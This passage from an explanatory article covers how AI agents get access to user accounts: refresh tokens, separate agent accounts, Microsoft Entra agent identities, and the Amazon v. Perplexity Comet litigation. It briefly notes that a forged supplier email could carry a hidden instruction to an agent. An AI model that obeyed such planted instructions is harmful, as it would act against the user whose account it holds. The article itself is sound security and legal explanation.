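Access tokens often expire after about an hour, but the agent's software may also hold a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. A thief who copies both may be able to use the account for months, within the same permissions. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the refresh token outside the virtual machine. Maria can cancel the access by removing the app from her account's list of connected apps, although some services keep accepting an access token until it expires.

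### Giving the agent its own account

Some services let a customer add other users. If the supplier's portal does, Maria can treat the agent like a new assistant:

1. She invites a user called "Invoice agent".
2. She gives it a role that can edit orders but not payment details.
3. The agent signs in with its own password or key.
4. The portal applies the role's limits to everything the agent does and records it under the agent's name.

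A thief who steals the agent's password gets only the agent's limited access. If Maria later finds a wrong order, she can see whether she or the agent changed it.

Similarly, she can give the agent a separate mailbox and forward only her suppliers' messages to it. The agent then sees far less than it would with Google's read-only permission. But its summary would come from its own address, which might confuse the accountant, and a message sent from a forged supplier address could still carry a hidden instruction to the agent.

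Many personal services have no way to give an agent its own limited access. A bank, for example, may not offer a limited role for a private customer's agent. Business software often charges for each extra user, and old accounts are easy to forget. *1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product for companies that avoids leftover accounts by creating an account on request, limiting it to one task and deleting it afterwards.

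### Microsoft Entra agent identities

Microsoft's Entra service offers companies a more formal version. An agent identity is an Entra account made for software that acts as an agent. A company sets one up and uses it in these steps:

1. A developer or administrator creates a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent.
2. Entra creates a separate identity from the blueprint for each agent. The company names a person who is responsible for it.
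3. An administrator grants the identity its permissions and can set conditions for its use.
4. When the agent starts work, its software uses the blueprint's credential to obtain a token for that one identity. The agent has no password.
5. The service checks the token, and the log shows the agent's identity.

The administrator can disable one agent without locking out an employee or stopping other agents made from the same blueprint. But the blueprint's credential needs strong protection, because anyone who holds it may be able to obtain tokens for all the agents made from that blueprint.

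Some services accept only user accounts. To have a mailbox, for example, an agent needs a user account as well as its agent identity. Entra can create a user account tied to the agent. An agent can also use a token that an employee has delegated to it. It then works with that employee's data, and the employee's name appears in the records again. Microsoft's April 2026 proposal would add a signed label to such tokens to show that an agent was involved.

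In November 2026, Microsoft began previewing a way for agents on Cloud PCs to reach on-premises applications, which are programs that a company runs on its own servers. Cloud PCs are Windows machines rented through Windows 365 for Agents. The on-premises programs are often old and not adapted for online use. An agent could, for example, look up a delivery in a warehouse program that has no connector, without using an employee's password.

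The preview is useful because a rented computer normally can't reach the office network. But it also gives a misled agent access to systems it previously couldn't reach. The permissions an application gives the agent's account determine what the agent can do there, and an old program may offer only two roles, "user" and "administrator". A company trying the preview should start with an application in which it can reverse the agent's mistakes.

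### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A service may refuse an agent even if the customer has approved it and the password is safe. The main court case on this concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, whose agent can shop in a customer's signed-in Amazon account.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be allowed to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. On 31 October 2025, Amazon demanded by letter that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and identify its agents openly (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued a few days later.

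Amazon's suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued that a customer can't authorise an outside company to enter Amazon's computers after Amazon has refused. *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 federal appeals court judgment, supported this argument. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held a website could revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their logins with that company.

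According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. It said Comet kept their login details on their own devices and never on Perplexity's servers. It also argued that Amazon mainly wanted to keep showing shoppers advertisements and sponsored results.

Amazon initially won a court order on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney told Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered those accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

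On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled that order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, as described in WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser on the user's computer, rather than Perplexity's servers, then contacts Amazon directly.

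The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool. They added that the CFAA is also a criminal law, so reading it broadly could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an agent. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing.

The judges ruled on a temporary order, not the whole case, and limited their decision to the two hacking laws. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the court says Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Goldman asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might bring claims against them instead. A customer like Maria could therefore break a website's rules by sending an agent there, even if neither she nor the agent's maker has hacked anything.

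The decision also favours some of the four arrangements over others. An agent in a virtual machine on Maria's laptop reaches websites through her computer, much as Comet does, while a hosted agent usually contacts them from its provider's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't go through the user's computer. That warning is the lawyers' reading of the judges' reasons, as no court in this case has yet applied the ruling to such an agent.

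Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, in the latest ruling, so Comet's agent could keep shopping on Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, which relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

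The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can't see passwords or payment methods. Even if that is true, it addresses only the complaint about login details, because Amazon also wants to know when an agent is using a customer's account and to decide whether to allow that.
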